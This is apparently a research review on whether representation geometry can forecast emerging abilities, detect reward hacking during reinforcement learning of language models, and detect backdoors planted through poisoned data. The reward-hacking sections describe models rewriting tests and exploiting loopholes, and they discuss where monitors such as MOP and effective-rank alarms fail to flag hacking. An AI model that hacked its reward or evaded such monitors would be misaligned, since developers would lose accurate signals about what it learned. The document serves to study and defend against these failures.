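Howe first applied this method to 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Many included an intervention, such as holding the overall size of the weights fixed, that changed the time to generalisation by up to a factor of 100. These runs were the source of the label-free spectral statistic whose 34,200-step lead did not hold up on new runs.

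The failure shows how an intervention can create a false precursor. If a training aid both flattens a network's spectrum and helps it generalise, a statistic that detects the flattening will appear to forecast generalisation in every run with the aid. But the aid will also flatten the spectrum of a network that cannot generalise, and the statistic will then give a false alarm. Howe found something like this when examining the runs individually.

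Another forecaster, which combined several measurements, gave 10,400 steps of warning on handwritten digits, or 60% of the delay before generalisation. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions, it gave no warning. The interventions changed the same measurements that had suppressed its false alarms. A simpler signal, based only on the content of the representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that merely looked promising.

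On modular arithmetic, no forecaster stayed within the 5% limit. Some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before they generalised. Raising the threshold would not fix this, because it would remove the true alarms before the false alarms from those blocked networks.

### The circuit behind copying

For language models, Howe chose the ability to copy patterns from earlier in a passage, whose mechanism researchers already understood. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Models do this copying with attention heads, units within a layer that each select earlier tokens and bring in information from them.

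A model that can copy will favour "sat" as the next word after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". This takes two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" carries a record of "cat". In the later layer, an induction head at the second "cat" attends to the token with that record and raises the probability of "sat". A model with one layer cannot do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

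Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, in models of every size with more than one layer. An induction head needs a previous-token head to exist first, which gives a reason to expect a warning. No comparable dependence connects a general collapse in rank to learning multiplication.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language in which each token influences the next and some passages repeat. The alarm goes off when any first-layer head directs at least a tenth of its attention to the previous token. The event it is meant to predict is an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text at two evaluations in a row.

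Copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier in every run. Howe used 15 of the runs to work out how to predict, from the alarm, a range of about 300 steps in which copying would appear. Copying appeared within the predicted range in all 15 of the other runs.

### Forecasts that need no look inside

These results need a comparison with simpler methods, and one of them requires no monitoring at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models:

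steps until induction heads form ∝ 1 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each passage. Doubling the batch size, for example, should bring the date forward by about 23%, measured in steps, although the model will have seen more tokens by then. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed dates, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.98 on a logarithmic scale.

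The formula predicts the same step for all 30 of Howe's runs because they share a batch size and passage length. A single prediction can still be useful here because the runs were so alike. Someone who had seen earlier runs of the recipe could predict that copying would appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400 and be right every time. The circuit-based forecast narrows that interval about sixfold, from 1,750 steps wide to 300, but much of the predictability comes from the recipe.

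The loss is a more obvious alternative warning sign, because repeated text becomes easier to predict once a model learns to copy. Olsson and colleagues could see this change as a bump in the training loss. Howe chose the loss threshold, 2.077, with hindsight, which favored the loss. Even so, the loss crossed the threshold a median of only 50 steps before copying appeared, and in the worst case 25 steps after.

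The loss could still rank the runs as well as the circuit, because rank correlation measures only whether the alarms come in the right order. An alarm that went off exactly when each event happened would score a perfect 1 without giving any warning. Howe had planned to compare the two signals by rank correlation alone, and acknowledges that this was a mistake because a signal can score well by detecting an event already in progress.

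The loss did somewhat better on five public sets of Pythia checkpoints, where it gave one checkpoint of warning. The circuit still gave an earlier warning in four of the five. Howe also notes that Pascal Notsawo and colleagues have used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a network will generalise in grokking, though not when.

Howe did not include effective rank in the language-model comparison, so there is no direct measurement of how much warning it would have given before the models learned to copy, or whether it would have warned earlier than the loss.

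### Negative runs made to order

A forecast from the recipe alone predicts copying even when copying is impossible. Howe tested the circuit-based alarm on 15 runs built to make copying impossible, ten without repetition and five with a single layer, and it did not go off in any of them. In the runs without repetition, the highest previous-token score was 0.061, well below the 0.10 threshold.

Howe had expected previous-token heads to form in the runs without repetition and set off the alarm. They didn't form, because each token in this language depends only on the one directly before it. When the model predicts the next token, the token it needs is already at its current position, so it gains nothing from attending to the position before that.

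Howe therefore tested for false alarms with a second language, in which the next token also depends on the token before the current one. In this language, a previous-token head is useful even if the model never copies. In ten runs where the model could not learn to copy, such heads still formed, and the alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The remedy was to require both a previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten trap runs or in the ten earlier runs without repetition. In ten runs that learned copying in the trap language, it put the dates in exactly the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The slight improvement alone was not a safe alarm, because in two of those ten runs it appeared too early and then faded.

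The trap language is probably the better model of real text. In English, the last two words usually predict the next one better than the last word alone does, so previous-token heads should be useful even without repetition. This makes the combined rule the more plausible candidate for a real monitor. But the rule includes a direct test of the ability it predicts, so it can improve forecasts only for abilities that engineers already know to test for.

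### From a fixed delay to a proportion

After the rule succeeded on wider models, Howe tried it with its original numbers on a new version of the first language, one that had different relations between tokens. The forecast held in nine out of ten runs.

The delay of about 975 steps between the alarm and the event turned out to depend on the training recipe. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Howe then looked back over 80 runs and found a more stable pattern, with the alarm coming about 84% of the way from the start of training to the event. If the alarm goes off at step 5,000, the central forecast for the event is step 5,950.

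This pattern came from existing data, so Howe tested it on five runs at a new learning rate. In all five, copying appeared within the predicted range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that range runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, four times as wide as the original forecast. Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%, or whether it would be the same for another ability.

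### What zero false alarms can establish

Across all these experiments, the combined rule raised no false alarms in Howe's 33 negative runs. Howe calls the rule's false-alarm rate certified, but with only 33 runs, the true rate could still be well above zero.

If the true false-alarm rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance that all 33 produce no false alarms is (1 − p)³³. A rule that raises a false alarm in one harmless run out of 20 would therefore have an 18% chance of passing this test. The chance drops to 5% when p is 8.7%, so the result shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this limit, which is 9.1% here.

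Only ten of the negative runs used the trap language, where a false alarm was a serious possibility. None of the ten produced one, but that result alone is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 negative runs without a false alarm.

The calculation also assumes that the negative runs resemble the runs the alarm will later monitor. The original rule gave no false alarms in ten runs, but when the language changed, it gave false alarms in all ten. No confidence bound from the first set could have predicted this, because such a bound accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for a new kind of training data.

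Howe recommends that AI developers build libraries of blocked runs, which are training runs that lack the data or the part of the network an ability needs. Developers usually train their largest model once, with no blocked run for comparison. For most abilities of concern, researchers also don't know which circuit to watch. Howe's scored forecasts cover one ability in two-layer models trained on a single consumer graphics card. The preregistrations are in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party, and the results still need independent replication.

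### Evidence from larger models

The order of events holds in larger models. Howe examined two generations of OLMo with thresholds fixed in advance. In the first, the previous-token head was present after 8 billion tokens of training, and copying passed its threshold by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and copying had appeared by the next checkpoint, at 21 billion. The checkpoints are so far apart that these results give only a rough idea of how long before copying the head appears.

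*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) independently checks part of this. It measured previous-token behaviour in two Pythia models and found a score of 0.37 in both at step 512, which matches Howe's reading at that step. By step 1,000, the score had risen to 0.95.

The same study tested whether a spectral statistic of the attention weights gives earlier warning. In fully trained models, this statistic identifies previous-token heads. But at step 512, it ranked the future previous-token head in the bottom 4% of heads, although the head's behaviour was already half formed. By step 1,000, the head ranked in the top 10%. The statistic changed together with the behaviour, and a preregistered test found that it could not identify the future head in advance.

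*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for geometry. Xu computed the effective rank of each attention head's output, though the paper calls this statistic a participation ratio. The measurements used sequences with a pattern to copy, in three models with about a billion active weights.

In Pythia-1B, the effective rank of the strongest induction head jumped from 2.6 to 27 by 0.54 billion training tokens. The head did not pass the threshold for induction until the checkpoint at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, but took no measurements between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In Howe's data, the smaller Pythia models were already copying by about 2.1 billion. If Pythia-1B did the same, the lead was closer to fourfold.

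The statistic rose one or two checkpoints early in all ten of the final induction heads that Xu examined, but Xu selected those heads because they had become induction heads. It also rises two to four checkpoints early in heads that end up attending mainly to the first token of any passage. Xu therefore treats it as a sign of specialisation in general, and needs a separate test to identify what a head is specialising in. We can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these results because there was only one run per model and there were no negative runs.

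Some of the ten heads also began copying long after the model had learned to copy, so a warning about a single head does not always indicate a new ability. In all three models, the heads that first performed induction overlapped with the final set by only about a third.

### Predicting one ability from others

The order in which models learn tasks may help forecast new abilities. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, followed 91 simple tasks through the pretraining of models with up to 13 billion weights. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic among the last. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Models usually learned combined tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, after the component tasks. An engineer could use an earlier model's record to guess which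 ability comes next, without measuring geometry.

Liu and colleagues also used representations to predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training. They found the tasks whose internal vectors were most similar to those of the combined task, then combined those tasks' accuracy curves. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The prediction for each step uses the other tasks' accuracy at that same step, so it gives no advance warning. The internal vectors also come only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so they can't be computed before the model has the ability.

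### Natural negative runs

The smaller Pythia models could allow a fairer test of label-free geometry because their public checkpoints cover more than one run per recipe, contrary to Howe's statement that public collections contain only one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. In one test, a model is given the numbers from 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to predict that 9 comes next. All ten models passed at each of the two largest sizes. At smaller sizes, some seeds never did, and the others learned the task at widely varying times.

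This fits an earlier finding in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) that models of the same size can solve a task or fail it completely depending on the random seed.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump in ability to attention. They took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that solved a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This restored most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint mainly lacked those patterns. The patterns and the ability appeared together, but the checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart, so the comparison would not have shown whether the patterns appeared a few hundred steps earlier.

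Researchers could compute effective rank throughout these runs and compare the seeds that learned a task with those that did not. Both groups would have the same recipe and data, unlike the groups in most of the grokking experiments. Some of the failed seeds might have learned the task with more training, as Billa's slow multiplication run may have done, so researchers would still need constructed negative runs.

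## Do they reveal reward hacking while it is being learned?

A warning based on representation geometry could help most with reward hacking, because the reward keeps rising while training goes wrong. Studies of representation rank in reinforcement learning go back to at least 2020, but they examined a different problem, in which agents lose the ability to do their task.

### Agents that stop playing well

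Many agents that play video games rely on a value network, which estimates the reward the agent can expect from its current situation. Waiting to see how much reward arrives is slow, so most of these agents learn by bootstrapping. Bootstrapping trains the network to match the reward from one move plus the estimate that an earlier copy of the network gives for the next situation.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping can gradually degrade the network. They measured rank in the second-to-last layer as the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. This measure counts nearly every weak direction. For the spectrum with eigenvalues 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, it gives 981, while the entropy formula gives 787 on the same singular values.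 When agents learned from recordings of Atari games, rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512. Scores generally worsened as rank fell, and eventually both collapsed at the same time.

Bootstrapping seems to cause the collapse, because rank did not collapse when the network learned from the rewards that followed. It still collapsed when the agents had four times as much data, or when the network restarted from scratch at every round. Networks whose rank had collapsed were also worse at fitting new targets, which suggests how a low rank could hurt performance. A penalty on the singular values limited the collapse and improved scores on Atari.

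Later work found a less reliable link. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), rank correlated with performance across a narrow range of training settings, but the correlation disappeared across a broad range. Some settings led to a collapsed rank but top performance, and others to a high rank but poor performance. A survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that a collapse to a very small rank still reliably identified agents that had failed to fit their data. However, it identified them at the end of training, so it gave no advance warning.

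*No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same problem in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which developers also use to tune language models. The rank of the policy, the network that chooses the agent's actions, fell in five of six Atari games, but performance collapsed in only three. An alarm for falling rank would therefore have been false in at least two games, unless those agents would have collapsed with more training.

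The inputs to the neurons of the last hidden layer grew rapidly before rank fell, but they also grew in every other game and simulated-robot task, including those where nothing collapsed, so their growth is not a reliable early warning. When rank collapsed, performance collapsed at the same time.

Moalla and colleagues also examined how a collapsed policy behaves. Most neurons in its last hidden layer were inactive, so it chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities whatever was on the screen.

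A model that successfully hacks its reward is in a very different state from a collapsed policy. It still responds to its input. To rewrite a test in Countdown-Code, for example, it has to find the test file and write a change that works. Its reward also rises, whereas the reward of a collapsed policy falls visibly on the reward curve. The evidence from games therefore supports an alarm based on rank mainly for failures that are already easy to notice.

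### Effective rank in failed runs of a language model

Gan and colleagues studied similar failures in a 4-billion-parameter language model that operates web pages. They trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Before this training, the model succeeded in 49% of test episodes. Training at a moderately high learning rate reduced that to 33%, and doubling the rate reduced it to zero.

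They measured effective rank in a late layer on about 2,000 fixed internal states. The rank was about 9 before reinforcement learning and close to 1 in the model that had got worse. In the model that had stopped working altogether, it was at least as high as at the start, so an alarm for falling effective rank would have missed the more serious failure.

The fall in rank did accompany real damage. When Gan and colleagues copied the original attention weights back into the degraded model, its success on tasks of intermediate difficulty rose from 11% to 37%, about where it had started. Restoring the other main type of layer raised it to 40%, while restoring a random set of weights of the same size raised it to only 19% on average. Restoring any single group of weights failed to repair the other model, which had stopped working.

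Effective rank did not track behaviour at all in a larger model with 8 billion weights. At learning rates that degraded the smaller model, the larger model's effective rank fell to about 2, but its top prediction still matched the original model's on 78% to 95% of the states. At the highest learning rate, its predictions changed drastically while its effective rank stayed high.

None of these models was hacking its reward. An agent could have tried to game the reward by declaring the task finished early, but that almost never happened. The damaged agents failed because they wrote invalid commands. The study therefore shows that effective rank does not reliably identify broken models, but it doesn't show how effective rank changes in a model that is hacking.

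### An alarm built into a reward model

The most developed geometric method for warning of reward hacking uses the representations of the reward model, the network that scores the policy's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train this network on pairs of responses labeled with which one people preferred. It can learn shortcuts, such as scoring longer answers higher, which the policy then exploits.

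Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model called InfoRM to filter out such shortcuts. It compresses each prompt and response into a short vector, typically 128 numbers, and computes the reward from that vector alone. For each number, the network produces an average and a spread, then draws a value at random from the corresponding bell curve. Training maximises

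ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − β × KL

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, and σ converts their difference into the probability of ranking them correctly. KL measures how far the bell curves for both responses are from a standard one, with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If every response had the standard curve, the vector would contain no information about the response. Training penalizes departures from this curve, so the network tends to keep only information that helps predict human preferences. This design is called an information bottleneck. A larger β compresses more, and 0.1 worked best.

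The alarm compares the policy's responses with those of the supervised model, the version from before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues pass the supervised model's responses through InfoRM and fit a Gaussian to the resulting vectors, which means computing their average μ and covariance matrix Σ. They then compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response's vector s:

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

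This is the distance from the average relative to how much normal responses vary in that direction. In a cigar-shaped cloud of points with a variance of 9 along its length and 1 across its width, a point 4 units from the centre has a squared distance of 16/9, or about 1.8, if it lies along the length, and 16 if it lies across the width.

If the supervised responses follow the Gaussian, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. This distribution gives each response a p-value, the chance that a supervised response would lie at least that far out. In the two-dimensional example, the p-values are 0.41 for the point along the length and 0.0003 for the point across the width. Miao and colleagues flag a response if its p-value is below a cutoff such as 0.01. They call the share of flagged responses the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP. A sharp rise in MOP is the sign of hacking.

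An earlier paper from the same group, *InfoRM* (2024), used a different statistic, the Cluster Separation Index, on the same kind of vectors. *InfoRM* groups the policy's responses with density-based clustering, multiplies the number of responses in each cluster by the distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest supervised response, and adds up the results. For example, a cluster of 90 responses centred 0.1 units from a supervised response and a cluster of 10 centred 5 units away give an index of 9 + 50 = 59, with most of the total coming from the smaller, more distant cluster.

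In a run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. *InfoRM* proposed stopping a run when the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far. This rule can catch a sudden jump but could miss hacking that spreads gradually, because each increase also raises the average. *InfoRM* acknowledges that the monitor has "some latency".

### What the outliers show

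Miao and colleagues tested the approach on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They generated responses to prompts from 15 datasets and used GPT-4 to label each response as hacked or normal by checking for severe repetition, needless refusals and content that strayed far from the question. In every combination of model and dataset, the responses labelled as hacked lay far from the supervised cloud.

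The normal responses from the same trained policies stayed close to the cloud, which matters more for false alarms. If MOP merely measured how much training had changed a policy, these responses should have drifted away too. In a comparison on Llama 2, only Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, which overlapped heavily under ordinary straight-line distance.

During training against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Miao and colleagues note that outliers appeared at the same time, which is true by definition because MOP counts outliers. GPT-4's comparison of the policy's answers with the supervised model's is a more independent check, and it also showed performance deteriorating late in these runs. Plots show both changes, but the results include no lead time, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

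Runs that used InfoRM to supply the reward can partly serve as negative runs. On prompts that asked for helpful answers, GPT-4's comparisons showed no late deterioration and MOP stayed low. On prompts that tested harmlessness, performance declined slightly and the responses drifted a little from the supervised cloud. But in these runs InfoRM supplied both the reward and the measurement, so they say less about false alarms under another reward model. (The group also uses the distance as a penalty during training, which puts the statistic itself under pressure.)

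Using MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 with a standard reward model gave substantially better answers than letting the run continue. It also worked better than the usual safeguard, a penalty that keeps the policy's word choices close to the supervised model's. The warning therefore came early enough to save a good version of the model, though some hacked responses may already have appeared by then.

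The method does not work on the representations of an ordinary reward model. When Miao and colleagues examined them, the responses were more scattered and outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. They conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's compressed vectors. Developers can train against any reward model, but to use the method they would also need to train an InfoRM as a monitor. That requires human preference data, so the method needs labels, unlike effective rank.

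The GPT-4 labels also limit what the results establish. If GPT-4 missed a subtle hack, the experiments would count the response as normal. Repetition, refusals and irrelevant text are visible in the answer itself, so GPT-4 could instead label a sample of responses at each checkpoint. To improve on that, MOP would need to cost less or detect hacking earlier.

Wang and colleagues distinguish several levels of reward hacking. Padding an answer exploits surface features that the reward model scores highly, while rewriting a test tampers with the environment that produces the reward. The InfoRM experiments concern faults in the text. A reward model trained on preferences between chat responses may not need the information that would reveal a rewritten test, and its bottleneck favors discarding unneeded information.

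### How many normal responses would MOP flag?

If the Gaussian fits, a cutoff of 0.01 flags about 1% of normal responses, so a healthy policy should have an MOP of around 1%, and a single flagged response means little. Among 1,000 normal responses, chance would produce about 10 flags, give or take 3. In a sample of that size, an MOP of 2% would be unusual, and 5% would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

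The actual rate could be much higher because the average and covariance are estimates. New responses tend to lie farther from an estimated centre than from the true one, and errors in the covariance matrix also increase the distances. With 128 coordinates and 1,000 supervised responses, the chi-squared cutoff would flag about 14% of new normal responses, even if the responses were exactly Gaussian. With 10,000, it would flag about 1.4%.

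Before the test, Miao and colleagues also make the supervised responses more Gaussian by keeping only those inside a central region. The fitted distribution is then narrower than the real one, so ordinary responses from outside that region may count as outliers. They also apply a mapping to the vectors that makes hacked responses stand out more. Anyone using MOP should therefore measure its baseline on a fresh set of supervised responses instead of assuming it is 1%.

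### Updates that change direction

In healthy reinforcement learning, the strongest direction of the total change to the policy's weights grows along a nearly straight path. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether hacking disturbs that path.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the starting weights from the weights at step 20 and found the strongest output direction of the difference. They did the same at step 80 and computed the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles.

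The similarity averaged around 0.8 in nearly every type of weight matrix in a clean run, and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run. These averages correspond to angles of about 37 and 53 degrees. Some layers in the hacking run had similarities below 0.1, so their strongest direction had changed almost completely. Similarity was also lower in the hacking run when using the five strongest directions instead of one.

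This difference between the runs could not have served as a warning. The similarity between steps 20 and 80 can't be computed until step 80, and the model was already hacking heavily by about step 50, when the reward from the loophole had levelled off near 0.9. Comparing earlier steps, such as 10 and 20, might have given a warning, but that would need testing on several runs of each kind.

The two runs may also have been at different stages of learning. A model that has nearly reached its maximum reward has less to gain from continuing in its earlier direction, whether or not it got there by reward hacking. A fairer control would be a clean run whose reward levelled off equally early.

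An intervention by Deng and colleagues provides better evidence that direction matters. They trained briefly on clean examples to find the main directions of legitimate learning, then restricted the reinforcement-learning updates to those directions. This delayed hacking without preventing the model from learning mathematics. Without the restriction, the model's score on tests that lacked the loophole peaked at 0.505 and had fallen to zero after two passes through the data. With updates restricted to ten directions, the score peaked at 0.541 and was still 0.510 after two passes. With only one direction, the loophole reward did not level off within 400 steps.

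Because rotation doesn't change effective rank, a monitor has to follow the directions themselves to detect this drift.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to track effective rank or intrinsic dimension through both hacking runs and matched clean runs. Of the statistics tested on hacking, the Cluster Separation Index is the most similar to cluster entropy, but unlike cluster entropy, it measures how far groups lie from earlier responses. The case for using any of these label-free statistics to detect reward hacking therefore rests on analogy with other kinds of failure.

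*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. It trained one model on programming problems with write access that made hacking possible, and another without that access. It then found the directions that represent three concepts, including taking shortcuts, in each model's activations. Learning to hack barely changed these directions. For all three concepts, the directions in both trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original model.

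That result doesn't rule out a change in effective rank, because a concept's direction can stay fixed while many more responses move along it, which would change the variance in that direction. But it suggests that the visible change may be in where the responses fall along existing directions, which a statistic that ignores direction would capture poorly.

Researchers already have suitable training set-ups for a direct test. They could train the same model on the same problems with and without a loophole, repeat each run with several seeds, and compute the statistics at every checkpoint. They should also compare any warning with a forecast of hacking that uses no geometry. SimHack, by Deng and colleagues, makes such a forecast before reinforcement learning begins. Its predictions captured how the onset of hacking shifted with model size, learning rate, the number of attempts per prompt and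 the order of the prompts.

### Why contraction is ambiguous

If effective rank falls during reinforcement learning, the reward curve can help an engineer tell whether the model is broken, but it can't distinguish reward hacking from success.

| Type of run | Training reward | Performance on the real task | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Rises | Rises | Fell in Tülu 3.1 |
| Broken | Falls | Falls | Fell or stayed high in the web agent |
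| Hacking | Rises | Falls | No direct measurements |

It isn't clear that hacking should lower effective rank at all. Imagine that the representations of a model's responses vary equally along 20 directions, with a variance of 1 in each. The model then learns a hack that shifts a response's representation by 6 units along a new direction and changes nothing else. If a share q of the responses are hacks, the variance along the new direction is 36 × q × (1 − q), which gives these values:

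| Share of responses that are hacks | Effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 |
| 5% | 20.8 |
| 20% | 17.4 |
| 50% | 14.7 |
| 80% | 17.4 |
| 100% | 20.0 |

Effective rank rises slightly while the hack is rare, which is when a warning would be most useful. It is lowest when half the responses are hacks, which SimHack uses to date the onset. It recovers as hacks become more common, because centring removes a shift that all responses share. An alarm set to go off when effective rank falls by a third would never go off.

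Other hacks would give different curves. If the model pasted the same test-rewriting code into every answer, the responses might become so alike that effective rank kept falling. Effective rank could instead rise if each problem needed its own exploit, because the responses could become more varied.

A statistic computed on a fixed probe set may show little sign of a hack if none of the inputs contains the loophole. Computing it on the model's own responses avoids that problem, but those responses also change in length, style and content as the model learns, and any of these changes can shift effective rank even when the model isn't hacking.

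## Do they reveal a backdoor as it is trained in?

Methods based on representation geometry can identify poisoned training examples, sometimes nearly all of them. But these methods rank individual examples, usually within one class and after training has finished. An alarm based on effective rank tracks one number for all the representations together, and a small group of poisoned examples barely changes it.

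### Ranking examples along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. If someone has slipped marked pictures of planes into the "bird" class, its representations form a large group of birds and a small group of planes. The method looks for the small group:

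1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Collect the late-layer representations of every training example with a given label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction along which they vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, repeat for the other labels, and retrain from scratch.

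This works because a separate group adds variance. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and their average lies a distance Δ from the clean average, the variance along the line between the two averages rises by ε(1 − ε)Δ². When Tran and colleagues added marked images of planes to the bird images, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

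Before filtering, the trigger worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images. The filter left at most 57 of the 250 or 500 poisoned images in the data, and often none. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as in a network trained without it.

However, the filter always removes a fixed number of images from each class, equal to 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the user expects. If the user expects at most 250, it removes 3,750 images across the ten classes, of which at most 250 are poisoned when the attacker has targeted one class. This is acceptable for cleaning data, because clean images are plentiful. The filter would be useless as an alarm, because it removes just as many images from a clean dataset.

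### Splitting each class in two

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also examines one class at a time. It takes the last hidden layer's representations of the examples in a class, reduces each vector to ten numbers, and uses k-means to split the results into two clusters. A network classifies a real speed-limit sign by the sign's own features but classifies a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign because of the mark, so the two kinds of example should produce different activations.

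On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

Because k-means also splits a clean class in two, a second test has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- *Size.* A poisoned cluster is usually small, while clean classes tended to split evenly. The worst clean cases split 70 to 30.
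- *Silhouette score.* Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned ones 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- *Retraining.* They trained a new network without the suspect cluster and used it to classify that cluster. It mostly assigned poisoned images to the class they had come from. This gave the right answer for all ten classes they examined, but it requires another training run.

### Why one number for the whole cloud barely moves

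An invented example shows the difference between ranking examples and monitoring a summary. Suppose the representations have 768 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and that poisoning one percent of the examples shifts their representations by 10 units in the same direction. The shift adds a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or 0.99.

| Statistic | Clean | With 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 1 | 1.99 |
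| Effective rank | 768 | 767.6 |
| Participation ratio | 768 | 767.0 |
| Stable rank | 768 | 386 |

The poisoned examples lie ten standard deviations from the clean ones along the shifted direction, so ranking examples by their position along it would find nearly all of the poisoned ones. But effective rank falls by only 0.05%, because the other 767 directions haven't changed. By comparison, effective rank can double or triple during healthy pretraining.

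Stable rank does much better in this example, but only because the spectrum starts out flat. Real spectra fall off steeply. If the 768 eigenvalues followed the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the same total variance, the largest would be about 106. A shift that raised the variance in one of the weaker directions from 1 to 1.99 would leave the largest eigenvalue, and so stable rank, almost unchanged. Effective rank would rise from 152.0 to 152.2. The same poisoning can therefore raise or lower effective rank, depending on the spectrum.

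**The detection limit.** The table also assumes that we know the variances exactly. In practice we estimate them from samples, so even a perfectly round cloud looks uneven by chance. Random-matrix theory predicts that with d coordinates and n samples, the estimated eigenvalues of a round cloud with unit variance spread from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². For 768 coordinates and 5,000 samples, the range is 0.37 to 1.94, although every true value is 1.

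An extra direction stands out from this spread only if its added variance exceeds √(d/n), here 0.39. The shift of 10 units adds more than that, and raises the largest estimated eigenvalue from 1.94 to about 2.30. A shift of 5 units adds only 0.25, so the largest eigenvalue stays at about 1.94. Its direction is almost unrelated to the shift, so ranking examples along it would fail too. Detecting that shift would take more than about 12,500 samples.

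Detecting a backdoor in pretraining would take far more samples. Poisoned text made up roughly two in a million of the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. At that share, a shift of 10 units adds a variance of 0.0002, and the limit would require about 19 billion samples. A probe set of ordinary text would probably contain no poisoned examples.

Sorting the examples by label helps a great deal because it concentrates the poisoned ones. If 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes is poisoned, and all of the poisoned examples carry one label, then about one in eleven examples with that label is poisoned. The same shift of 10 units adds a variance of 8.3 within that class, compared with 0.99 across the whole dataset. This sorting is possible with a classifier's training data, but ordinary text has no labels to sort by.

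**SPECTRE**, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, addresses uneven spectra. It estimates how much the clean examples vary in each direction and rescales each direction by that amount before looking for outliers. Suppose one direction has a natural variance of 25, and poisoning raises another's from 0.25 to 2.25. The first still has the larger variance, so plain spectral signatures would rank examples along the wrong direction. After rescaling, the first direction has a variance of 1 and the poisoned one has a variance of 9.

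The estimate must be robust, meaning that a minority of outliers can't influence it much. An ordinary estimate would include the poisoned examples, and dividing by it would make the variance 1 in every direction, erasing the signal. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) notes that SPECTRE outperforms the original method under several attacks.

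### When the poisoned group is large

Tamang tested the two 2018 methods separately and together, on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with five random seeds at each poisoning rate. The combined score averages an example's spectral rank within its class and a flag that marks examples in a small cluster. The flag doesn't apply to clusters that hold more than 35% of a class.

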